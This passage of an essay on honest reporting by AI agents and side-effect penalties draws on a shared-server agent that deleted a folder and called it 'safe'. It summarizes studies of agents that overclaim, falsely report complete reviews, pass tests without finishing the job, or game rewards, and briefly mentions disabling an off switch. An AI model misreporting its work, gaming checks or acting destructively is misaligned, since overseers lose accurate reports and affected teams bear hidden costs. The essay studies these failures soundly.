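Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, "All tests pass, but none of them covers refunds" stops the user from inferring that refunds were tested.

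The third step of the user's reasoning assumes that the agent would know about any important gap. If the agent knew that refunds were untested and kept quiet, it deliberately misled the user, even though it said nothing false. If it had never considered refunds, it may have followed all of Grice's maxims as far as it could tell. The user still draws the same false conclusion, because they can't tell whether the agent mentioned no gap because none exists or because it hasn't noticed one.

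The server agent could have given a narrower report, "I searched our repository and found no uses of this folder", but this has the same weakness. It is true, but a busy user may take it to mean that nobody uses the folder. Adding "I didn't search other teams' code" would prevent that misunderstanding.

### Sincerity and care

Grice's maxim of Quality, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forbids saying what you believe to be false and, separately, saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence". The server agent was sincere, since it believed what it said, but it was not careful, because it lacked adequate evidence for the claim.

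An honest speaker doesn't have to investigate everything they mention. The case for investigating first is strong when the listener will rely on the statement instead of checking, when the speaker has some reason for doubt, and when a check costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. The last condition lends itself to a rough calculation. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that another team uses the folder, that the harm would be $864, and that a message to the other teams would reveal the use 80% of the time. The message is then worth

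0.05 × 0.80 × $864 = $34.56.

If the message takes $10 of people's time, the agent should send it, because it is worthwhile whenever the chance of another user is above about 1.4%. The threshold would be even lower if the calculation included the six-hour delay and the blame that fell on the analyst.

The calculation applies to the decision to delete the folder, since a check can prevent harm only if it comes before the deletion. The agent has a separate obligation about what it says afterward, which it can meet without further investigation by claiming only what its existing checks support.

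An agent that has never considered other teams can't judge whether asking them is worthwhile. But its developers can build in a general habit of asking who else can read a folder before deleting it.

### Do AI systems assert anything?

Norms of assertion apply only to things that can assert, and several philosophers doubt that current AI systems can. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They argue that a language model with no fine-tuning fails the first requirement, while a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

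According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings shape its behavior during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility isn't bad for chatbots and they can't be sanctioned. Butlin and Viebahn compare such a system to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say that it makes assertions.

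Almotahari reaches the same conclusion on ethical grounds. In the best cases of human assertion, speakers pass on knowledge because they care about getting things right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. When two parties work together, a party who receives this respect owes respect in return. Almotahari argues that we owe no such respect to language models, so they must lack it toward us, and therefore they can't cooperate in Grice's sense or assert. At most, they may be like reliable clocks, which people learn from without being told anything. Almotahari thus infers a fact about the models from a claim about what we owe them, but someone who is unsure whether a model has discursive respect has reason to be just as unsure of that claim.

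Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, which they call proto-assertion. When a parent asks a toddler what happened today and the toddler answers "zoo!", it is unclear whether the toddler has asserted anything, because toddlers only partly understand their words and the rules for making statements. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions too. As evidence that models have something like beliefs, they cite an experiment in which researchers made a model treat false statements as true by altering its internal activity.

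Another proposal is that an AI system speaks on behalf of someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares the system to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for her request. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, since no person chose or approved its words. The proposal fits some deployed systems better. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues. A company that has an agent report to its staff on changes to a shared server may be in a similar position.

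Whichever view is right, a user who reads "this was safe" and doesn't ask the other teams has relied on those words. Similarly, a driver who relies on a stuck fuel gauge can run out of fuel even though the gauge doesn't assert anything. The earlier calculation of how much the word "safe" should lower a reader's estimate of risk also doesn't depend on whether the agent is asserting anything. It uses only how often an agent produces the word with and without a given harm, and the same calculation would work for the gauge.

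If agents can't assert, the people who build and deploy them are obliged not to let an agent write "safe" where readers will take the word to cover effects that the agent can't detect. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it. The company that sells the server agent has a reputation to stake, even though the agent may have none that matters to it.

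## Reports that state what was checked and what was not

If an agent shouldn't write "this was safe" about effects it can't detect, its developers have to give it an alternative. One option is a scope-qualified report, which states what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what it didn't check. Here is how the shared-server agent could have written one.

| Part | The agent's line | What the line adds |
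|---|---|---|
| Object or version | "The 240 GB cache folder, as it stood at 2 p.m. on Tuesday" | Ties the report to one folder at one time |
| Check | "I searched our team's repository for the folder's path" | Lets someone else repeat the search |
| Conditions | "I searched the current version of the code for the exact path, and ran no programs" | Shows that a program that assembles the path from pieces would have escaped the search |
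| Result | "No matches. I deleted the folder, and the disk has 240 GB more free space" | Gives the finding without a verdict about safety |
| Known exclusions | "I checked nothing outside that repository, including other teams' code and the server's scheduled jobs" | Shows that nobody has looked in the place where the weekly job is |
| Assumptions | "I assumed that every program that reads the folder is in our repository" | Exposes the false premise, so that the user can dispute it |
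| What would reveal a miss | "If a job on this server fails or slows down in the next month, check whether it used this folder" | Helps the other team trace its bill to the deletion |

The agent could have known all of this except the assumption, which it labels as one. The report is most useful before the deletion. Even if the report came afterward, the user would have had until the job's next run to ask around. The other team could then have put one shared copy on another disk, for $21.60 instead of $864.

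### Exclusions that the agent never thought of

But an agent can list only the exclusions it thinks of. The original server agent never considered scheduled jobs, so it would have left them out of its list.

But an agent can state the limits of what it checked without listing everything it left unchecked. "I checked nothing outside our repository" covers the weekly job even if the agent has never thought of such a job, because the sentence describes only what the agent did. An agent usually has a log of every tool call it made, so if the log contains no search of another repository, the agent can conclude that it didn't search one. The closed-world assumption, which was false for programs on the server, is reasonable for a complete log.

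If a report says only that the agent checked nothing outside the repository, a user who hasn't thought of other teams may still not think of them, because nearly everything is outside the repository. Reports are therefore more useful when they name specific things the agent didn't check, even though the list is never complete. Developers can choose some of these items in advance. For example, they can have the agent say whether it checked other users' jobs whenever it deletes something on a shared machine.

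### Two levels of assurance

Accountants have a similar problem when they vouch for information without examining every record behind it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law.

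For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. This is not a guarantee, partly because accountants test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk. They then state the conclusion in a negative form, usually in words like "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the information is materially misstated".

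Someone who hasn't looked at anything can truthfully write that nothing has come to their attention. To prevent this, the standard requires enough work to make the assurance meaningful, which means likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". It also requires the report to summarize the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

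The server agent's search does not meet the requirement of meaningful assurance about other teams, because its empty result was no evidence about their jobs. The agent could truthfully have reported "No use by other teams has come to my attention", but that would have given the reader no reason for more confidence.

When accountants can't get enough evidence, the standard requires them to limit the conclusion with an "except for" clause, decline to give one, or withdraw. They can't use the negative wording instead. The standard also allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. An agent could similarly write "Our team's tests pass without the folder. I have no basis for a conclusion about other teams."

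Several other parts of the standard carry over to agents:

- The report must identify the criteria for its conclusion, because otherwise each reader can interpret the conclusion differently. "Safe" names no criteria, whereas "breaks no scheduled job and adds less than $50 to the cloud bill" does.
- The accountant asks the client to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and considers whether the person confirming this is likely to be well informed. An agent can ask its user who else reads the folder, but should bear in mind that the user may not know.
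- The accountant's records must let an experienced outsider understand what work the accountant did and what it showed. An agent's log can serve the same purpose.

The server agent's report lacks the independence of an assurance report, which comes from someone other than the party responsible for its subject. The agent was reporting on a deletion it had carried out itself. Accountants must also respond if they learn of facts that would have changed their report, though they don't have to look for them. The agent's session is over by the time the download bill arrives, so nobody will correct its report unless the company gives someone that job.

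An accountant can also carry out steps agreed with the client and report only the findings, without drawing a conclusion. The standard treats this as a different kind of work from assurance. The server agent's seven lines are closest to this kind of report. They suit a user who can judge what the findings mean, but a user who doesn't know what a scheduled job is may need more help.

### Claims that go beyond the agent's records

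Agents' current reports often fall short of this standard. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from developers' real conversations with coding agents. They compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool output, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The conversations came from early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

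A claim can be unfaithful to the evidence by *contradicting* it or by *exceeding* it. In a case of the first kind, an agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen to 14, but the directory listing showed ten. In a case of the second kind, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested whether it would start with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent wrote that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Nothing in the agent's records had contradicted the claim, but the test hadn't involved the real program.

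Yang and colleagues stress that a gap in the evidence doesn't show that a claim is false. They call a claim unfaithful only if the agent asserted something identifiable that its records don't establish, so the lack of a test isn't enough by itself.

The server agent searched only one team's repository, so it didn't have enough evidence to say "This was safe." A reviewer could have seen this from the log without knowing about the weekly job.

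Software can do some of this checking. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. Judged against the researchers' own labels, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Often the agent had edited the code and passed a test, but treated this as proof of something broader. The researchers therefore recommend that an agent claiming success state which version the claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. For the plugin, the agent would report that the plugin started in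 19 milliseconds with a mock client, and add "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

A report can also be too cautious. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places when it had added it in only six. A good correction still reports those six and says that the seventh is missing. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the finished work, so a training method that penalizes only false claims could teach agents to leave finished work out of their reports.

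### Asking for the scope isn't enough

A developer might tell agents to state what they checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example to find security problems, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files fit within each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

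In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The researchers designed the reviews to be demanding, so the rates don't describe ordinary work.

Unlike the server agent, these agents had the information they left out of their reports, because their own tool calls showed which files they had opened. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete over reports that disclose gaps, but they didn't test this.

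The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%. So a candid report shows the user that work remains, but it isn't evidence of a thorough review.

Agents don't reliably say what they did and didn't check, so the harness could do it for them. The researchers found which files each agent had opened by running a program on its log, without using a model's judgment. A harness could produce the lines for the object, the check, its conditions and its result in the same way, and leave the assumptions to the agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It concludes that trust in an agent that analyzes product experiments comes partly from an enforced report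 format, and that reliability falls where no such format applies.

### When a tool leaves out its limits

A report drawn from the log can still be wrong if the tool output in the log is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies an AI research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, its tool retrieved at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. The search had worked as designed, but the output the assistant received left out the 20-document limit.

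Jeffries wrote up real tool results twice each, once without stating their limits and once with the limits stated. Three models then answered a user's question from the write-ups. The table shows how often the models made a claim that was false or unsupported by the evidence.

| What the text left out | Example | Overclaims with limits omitted | Overclaims with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The search stopped after a million characters | 100% | 8% |
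| Completeness | The list stopped at 20 documents | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Source of an identifier | The number belonged to a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

The map φ from earlier predicts the results in the first three rows. An archive with 20 matching documents and one with 4,772 produce the same text, so the agent represents them in the same way. The agent's model therefore omits whatever its tools leave out, but the agent can report the cap once the text includes it.

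The experiment probably overstates the benefit of disclosure alone, because some of the improved texts also contained instructions, such as one not to tell the user that a term was absent. The agents also had to answer at once, whereas a deployed agent could have searched again. Jeffries built the cases from defects already found in one system, so the rates don't show how common such defects are.

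Even when the limits were omitted, 38% of the answers about incomplete lists contained no overclaim. The grading rules allowed an agent to write that the search had returned 20 documents, but not that the archive contained only 20. An agent that reports what its search returned, rather than what exists, can stay truthful even when it doesn't know the results were capped.

Missing information wasn't the main problem with identifiers. Users asked for a scan number, but the tool output contained only a document number. Agents usually presented the document number, or part of a web link, as the scan number, even when a label marked it as a document number. Only 7 of 120 answers correctly noted that the output contained no scan number. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce this distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

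A second model that checks the first one's answer inherits the same gaps. Jeffries showed three models 30 false answers about scope, completeness and uncertainty. The models accepted the answers in all 90 judgments when the tool output omitted the limits, and rejected them in all 90 when it included the limits.

In another test, reviewers judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. When given verified facts from outside the tool output, they accepted 61% of the answers if asked whether each was supported, but none if asked whether it was correct. Without those facts, they accepted nearly all of them whichever question they were asked. This limits detectors like the one from Yang and colleagues, which compares claims with the agent's records and so cannot detect what a tool left out of them.

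The server agent's most careful sentence, "I searched our repository," could have the same problem. If its search tool skipped very large files without a notice, the sentence would be false, and the agent would have no reason to doubt it. Jeffries found a similar gap in Hermes, a popular open-source agent whose search tool cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. A developer who adds the missing notice to such a tool improves the reports of every agent that uses it.

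### Passing a check without finishing the job

A check can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it on, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In Django, calling flush on a certain kind of output had no effect. A model tried to fix this by making every write flush automatically, but left the flush command itself broken.

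The test for the bug wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had themselves caused a flush, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record after the write and then called flush, the repair failed. The repair also caused a new error when the output accepted text but had no flush command. A report that said only "All tests pass" would have been true but would have omitted both problems.

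Gao describes a piece of evidence by the version of the code, the check, the stage the check reached, the operation it concerned, and the observation that counted as proof. In the Django case, the observation was real but came from the wrong operation. Similarly, suppose the server agent had run its team's tests after the deletion and they had passed. If the tests use a small sample of data stored elsewhere, the pass shows nothing about who needs the folder. The report's conditions line should therefore include where the tests got their data.

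The result line also needs a third value, "unknown", besides pass and fail. In another of Gao's cases, a model's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, so the correct result was "unknown", but the model declared the bug fixed.

A report can give the right verdict and still contain errors. In a separate experiment, Gao gave models records of checks and asked what the records established. All 122 answers the models delivered had the correct verdict, but 16 misreported facts and 11 others claimed more than the records supported. Grading only the verdicts would have missed these errors. Gao's case studies show how such errors arise, but not how often they occur in practice.

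An agent's work can pass the available checks and still fall far short of the request. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. For each new agent, the builder could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the result on six hidden ones. Agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A report that an agent passed its example cases is therefore useful only if it says that there were two.

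### Whether readers act on stated limits

A report of what was and wasn't checked, however good, is useless if nobody reads it. Experiments on warnings and disclaimers have had discouraging results, although none tested a report of this kind. Yang and colleagues also note that the effect of their recommended wording on readers' decisions has not been tested.

General warnings seem to do little to improve people's judgment of advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions with advice from a language model. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text and less direct advice all made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. According to the paper, the effect of a fixed disclaimer may also fade with long use.

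More specific warnings can fail too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 writers received AI-written paragraphs expressing their views and could edit them. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, such as one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on whether the writers edited the text. The writers may not have minded the AI's changes, whereas a user of the server agent has a clear reason to care about a broken job.

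A disclaimer might even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI system was honest about its limits. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, which suggests that the ratings didn't measure much.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing how much detail a statement of limits should give. In the experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each reasoning step, some highlighting on uncertain words, and some none of these.

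Scores for each step made people less likely to check other sources, and highlighted words made them agree with the model more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking. A seven-part report could also discourage checking if its length makes the agent's work look thorough.

An agent should first state the most important thing it did not check, worded as something for the reader to do: "Before I delete this, ask the other teams whether they use it." The full report can follow for anyone who wants it.

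The opening line is worth including even if few users act on it. In the earlier calculation, asking the other teams was worth $34.56 and cost $10, a net gain of $24.56. If reading the line takes $0.50 of a user's time, it breaks even when just over 2% of users act on it.

The line suggesting that users ask other teams is less useful if it appears in every report. When an agent deletes its own scratch file in a private workspace, asking other teams wastes time, and users who keep seeing the suggestion in such cases will learn to skip it. Developers can reduce this problem by showing the line only when the harness detects that other accounts can read the folder.

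Researchers could test whether such reports help by giving users the same proposed deletions with either "this is safe" or a report of what was checked and what was not. Some of the folders would be shared with another team that needs them. The report would have to make users ask about the shared folders more often than the private ones, because a report that made them ask equally often about both would only slow them down.

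## Penalising change without listing the harms

A report can show a user where an agent didn't look, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing damage there. One way proposed to prevent such damage is to make the agent change as little as possible. A robot that leaves a room mostly as it found it will not break a vase, even if nobody has told it about vases. Researchers developed this idea mainly between 2016 and 2022, for agents in small simulated worlds, and a method from 2026 adapts it to language-model agents.

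### Reward minus a penalty

The simulated agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, a number that measures success at their task. An impact penalty subtracts a cost for changing the surroundings, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of the form

r(s, a) − λ × d(s′, b).

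Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that results. The baseline b is a state to compare s′ with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. An agent that has to make an omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs. Walking through a vase saves an agent only a little time, so the penalty is larger than the gain.

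The choice of baseline matters because each option can create a bad incentive.

| Baseline | What the result is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may stop other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison can miss delayed effects |

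Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state problem with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline penalises the agent at every step while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The server agent could similarly free 200 GB, collect its reward, and fill the disk again.

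The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. But when an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the damage, so the agent isn't penalised for it. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline if the agent then did nothing. In their experiments, they used a perfect model of the environment for these simulations. On the shared server, a simulation would show the download bill only if it included the weekly job.

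Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee inside the car, so the car would not be penalised for spilling it while driving.

### Relative reachability

A simple way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But any irreversible change then costs the maximum, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach:

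d(s′, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(b, x) is 1 if the agent can get from b to x and 0 if it can't. This measure is called relative reachability.

Suppose an agent moves around a three-by-three grid with a vase in the middle square. The agent starts at the middle of the left side, earns 10 points for reaching the middle of the right side, and loses 1 point per move. Each state consists of the agent's square and the condition of the vase. There are 8 states with the vase intact, since the agent can't enter the middle square without breaking it, and 9 with it broken. The agent can reach all 17 states before the vase breaks but only 9 afterward, so breaking the vase has a deviation of 8/17.

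| Route | Moves | Task reward | Deviation | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 8/17 | 3.3 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The agent takes the longer route whenever λ is above 4.25, although nobody listed the vase as something to protect.

The relative reachability penalty rises with damage but soon levels off. In an example with two vases from the same paper, breaking one puts half of the four possible arrangements out of reach, and breaking the other puts another quarter out of reach. With 100 vases, breaking the first still adds 1/2 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds less than 1/2 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people, but people would then have to supply some of the values that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

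### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

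Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent's reward becomes

r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

The argument for this method is that harmful changes tend to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a factory's equipment hampers every goal that depends on it, including whatever the designers wanted but failed to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore remain able to pursue the intended one.

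The grid shows why even random goals can work. Suppose that an auxiliary goal assigns a random value to each of the 17 states, and that the agent could eventually settle in the best one it can reach. There is an 8/17 chance that the best state has an intact vase, in which case breaking the vase makes the goal harder to satisfy. With five such goals, the chance that at least one suffers is

1 − (9/17)⁵ ≈ 96%.

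Turner and colleagues likewise found that five random goals were enough in a small test where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. A version of the method that planned ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in each of five small grid worlds. Relative reachability failed in two of them, though Turner and colleagues expect it to pass those too if it uses the stepwise baseline and penalises gains.

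### The SafeLife experiment

Grid worlds with a few dozen states are much simpler than an office server. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked areas, and loses none for destroying green patterns along the way.

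Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that no person designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used the images it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. It then trained on the real task, with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps.

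The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have developed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
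| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented side effects as well as or better than attainable utility preservation on the three tasks without new yellow cells. But the agent earned less reward with it on all three, and usually earned none on the remaining task. Attainable utility preservation also had a narrow range of useful settings, and when the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

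These results are good evidence that a penalty can protect things the task reward leaves out, even in a complicated world. However, the agent could see the green cells, and the autoencoder learned from images that included them, so SafeLife didn't test whether a penalty can prevent harms that the agent can't represent.

### Whether a penalty reaches unrepresented effects

An agent has to calculate any such penalty from its own representation of the world. If the map φ gives the same representation whether or not a harm occurs, the penalty is also the same, however large λ is.

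Suppose the agent in the grid represents only its own position and not the vase. Its model then has nine states, and it can still reach all of them whichever route it takes. Both routes have a deviation of 0, so the agent walks through the vase at any value of λ.

Auxiliary goals can protect against a harm they don't mention. The autoencoder's goal, for example, reduced the damage to green cells without referring to them. On the shared server, though, the agent can delete the cache folder without becoming less able to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Suppose these goals are to keep its team's tests passing, to build the team's software quickly and to have free disk space. Deleting the folder doesn't affect the first two and helps with the third. The agent is penalised only for freeing disk space, which is what the user asked it to do.

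A random goal might favor having the folder's contents at hand. But the agent could download them again for $21.60, and Turner and colleagues show that their penalty is small for changes that are easy to reverse. The other team, however, can no longer run its job without paying $864 and waiting six hours.

The penalty could even favor the wrong deletion. Suppose the agent could free the same space by deleting its own team's old logs, which nobody else uses. A penalty based on reachability would probably be higher for the logs than for the cache, because the logs can't be recovered.

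One could add the other team's options to the calculation. Turner and colleagues cite a method that preserves another agent's ability to reach its goals, but say that in their own work they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". They also acknowledge that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. The agent or its designers would have to know that someone runs the weekly job before they could protect it by including that team's options.

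A penalty can still reduce hidden harm by making the agent do less. If ten folders each have an independent 5% chance of having a hidden user, deleting all ten has about a 40% chance of affecting somebody, while deleting one has a 5% chance. This helps when the agent is deleting more than it needs to, but much less when the task itself requires the harmful change, because a λ high enough to save the cache folder may also stop the agent from freeing any space.

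### Requirements for real use

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that a method for preventing side effects should meet three requirements before anyone relies on it in the real world. It should come with guarantees about what it prevents and under which conditions. It should work when the agent can see only part of its surroundings and can't predict them exactly. And it should permit large changes when they are beneficial. They examined relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and a related method that preserves the ability to do future tasks, and concluded that none met all three.

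Schimpf and Fluri offer arguments rather than experiments, but the earlier results support much of their case. They object, for example, that an agent has to learn its auxiliary values before the penalty can protect anything. In SafeLife this took 1.1 million steps, and an agent can't safely learn them on a company server by deleting things at random. Training in a simulator would be safer, but a simulator that omits the weekly job can't teach the agent about it.

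Schimpf and Fluri concede that attainable utility preservation might work wherever an agent can learn to estimate values, even if it can't see everything. That would make the method usable on more systems, but the estimates would still leave out effects that don't change what the agent observes.

### A penalty for language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents, such as *Task Success Is Not Enough*, count unwanted side effects but don't train or steer agents with a penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do steer them with one. Their method replaces the agent's auxiliary values with scores from several outside overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent proposes some actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing, and rates how useful each one is. A program then chooses the action with the highest value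 of

U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, default)|,

where U is the agent's rating and qᵢ is the score from overseer i.

The program also adjusts λ after each action. It observes a loss ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and can be as high as 1, and adds η × (ℓ − α) to λ. The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of loss, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and each action with no loss lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in ten is a violation.

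Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with unethical choices labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each assigned one issue, such as honesty or harm. The results for one game were as follows.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
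| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest choice | 0% | 35.0 |

The method also kept the rate of harmful changes near its target in a separate coding test. Outside overseers could also help with effects that the agent's model leaves out, if one of them had information the agent lacked, such as access to the other team's code.

The guarantee that losses will settle near the target depends on someone observing them. Overman and Bayati show that it still holds if the delay is limited, so a bill that arrives next week is not a problem in itself. But if nobody connects the bill with the deletion, the program records a loss of 0 and lowers λ, so each hidden harm makes the agent slightly less cautious. Overman and Bayati add that a method for controlling long-run averages is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

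### Learning about harms from people

People affected by an agent often know things that its model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) tested ways for an agent to learn a penalty for side effects from these people. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a program to predict the penalty in new situations, and plans again using the predictions. The task still comes first, but the user can allow some "slack", which is the most task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. On the three-by-three grid, avoiding the vase reduces the task reward from 8 to 6, so the agent needs a slack of 2.

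The researchers compared several kinds of feedback in simulations of their box-pushing robot, which can dirty a rug, and a car that can splash pedestrians. Corrections, in which a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed the fewest examples. Having a person approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples, if the person rejected even mild harms. Demonstrations of the task were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

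Feedback worked much less well when the agent's model lacked the relevant feature. In one test, the robot could represent whether it was pushing the box but not what kind of floor it was on. It was penalised for pushing the box on the rug but not elsewhere. Because it represented both situations the same way, the feedback appeared contradictory. Similarly, if someone tells the server agent that a deletion was harmful, it may learn to avoid all deletions or all folders named "cache". To learn which deletions are harmful, it needs some way to represent who else uses a folder.

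### Changing the surroundings instead

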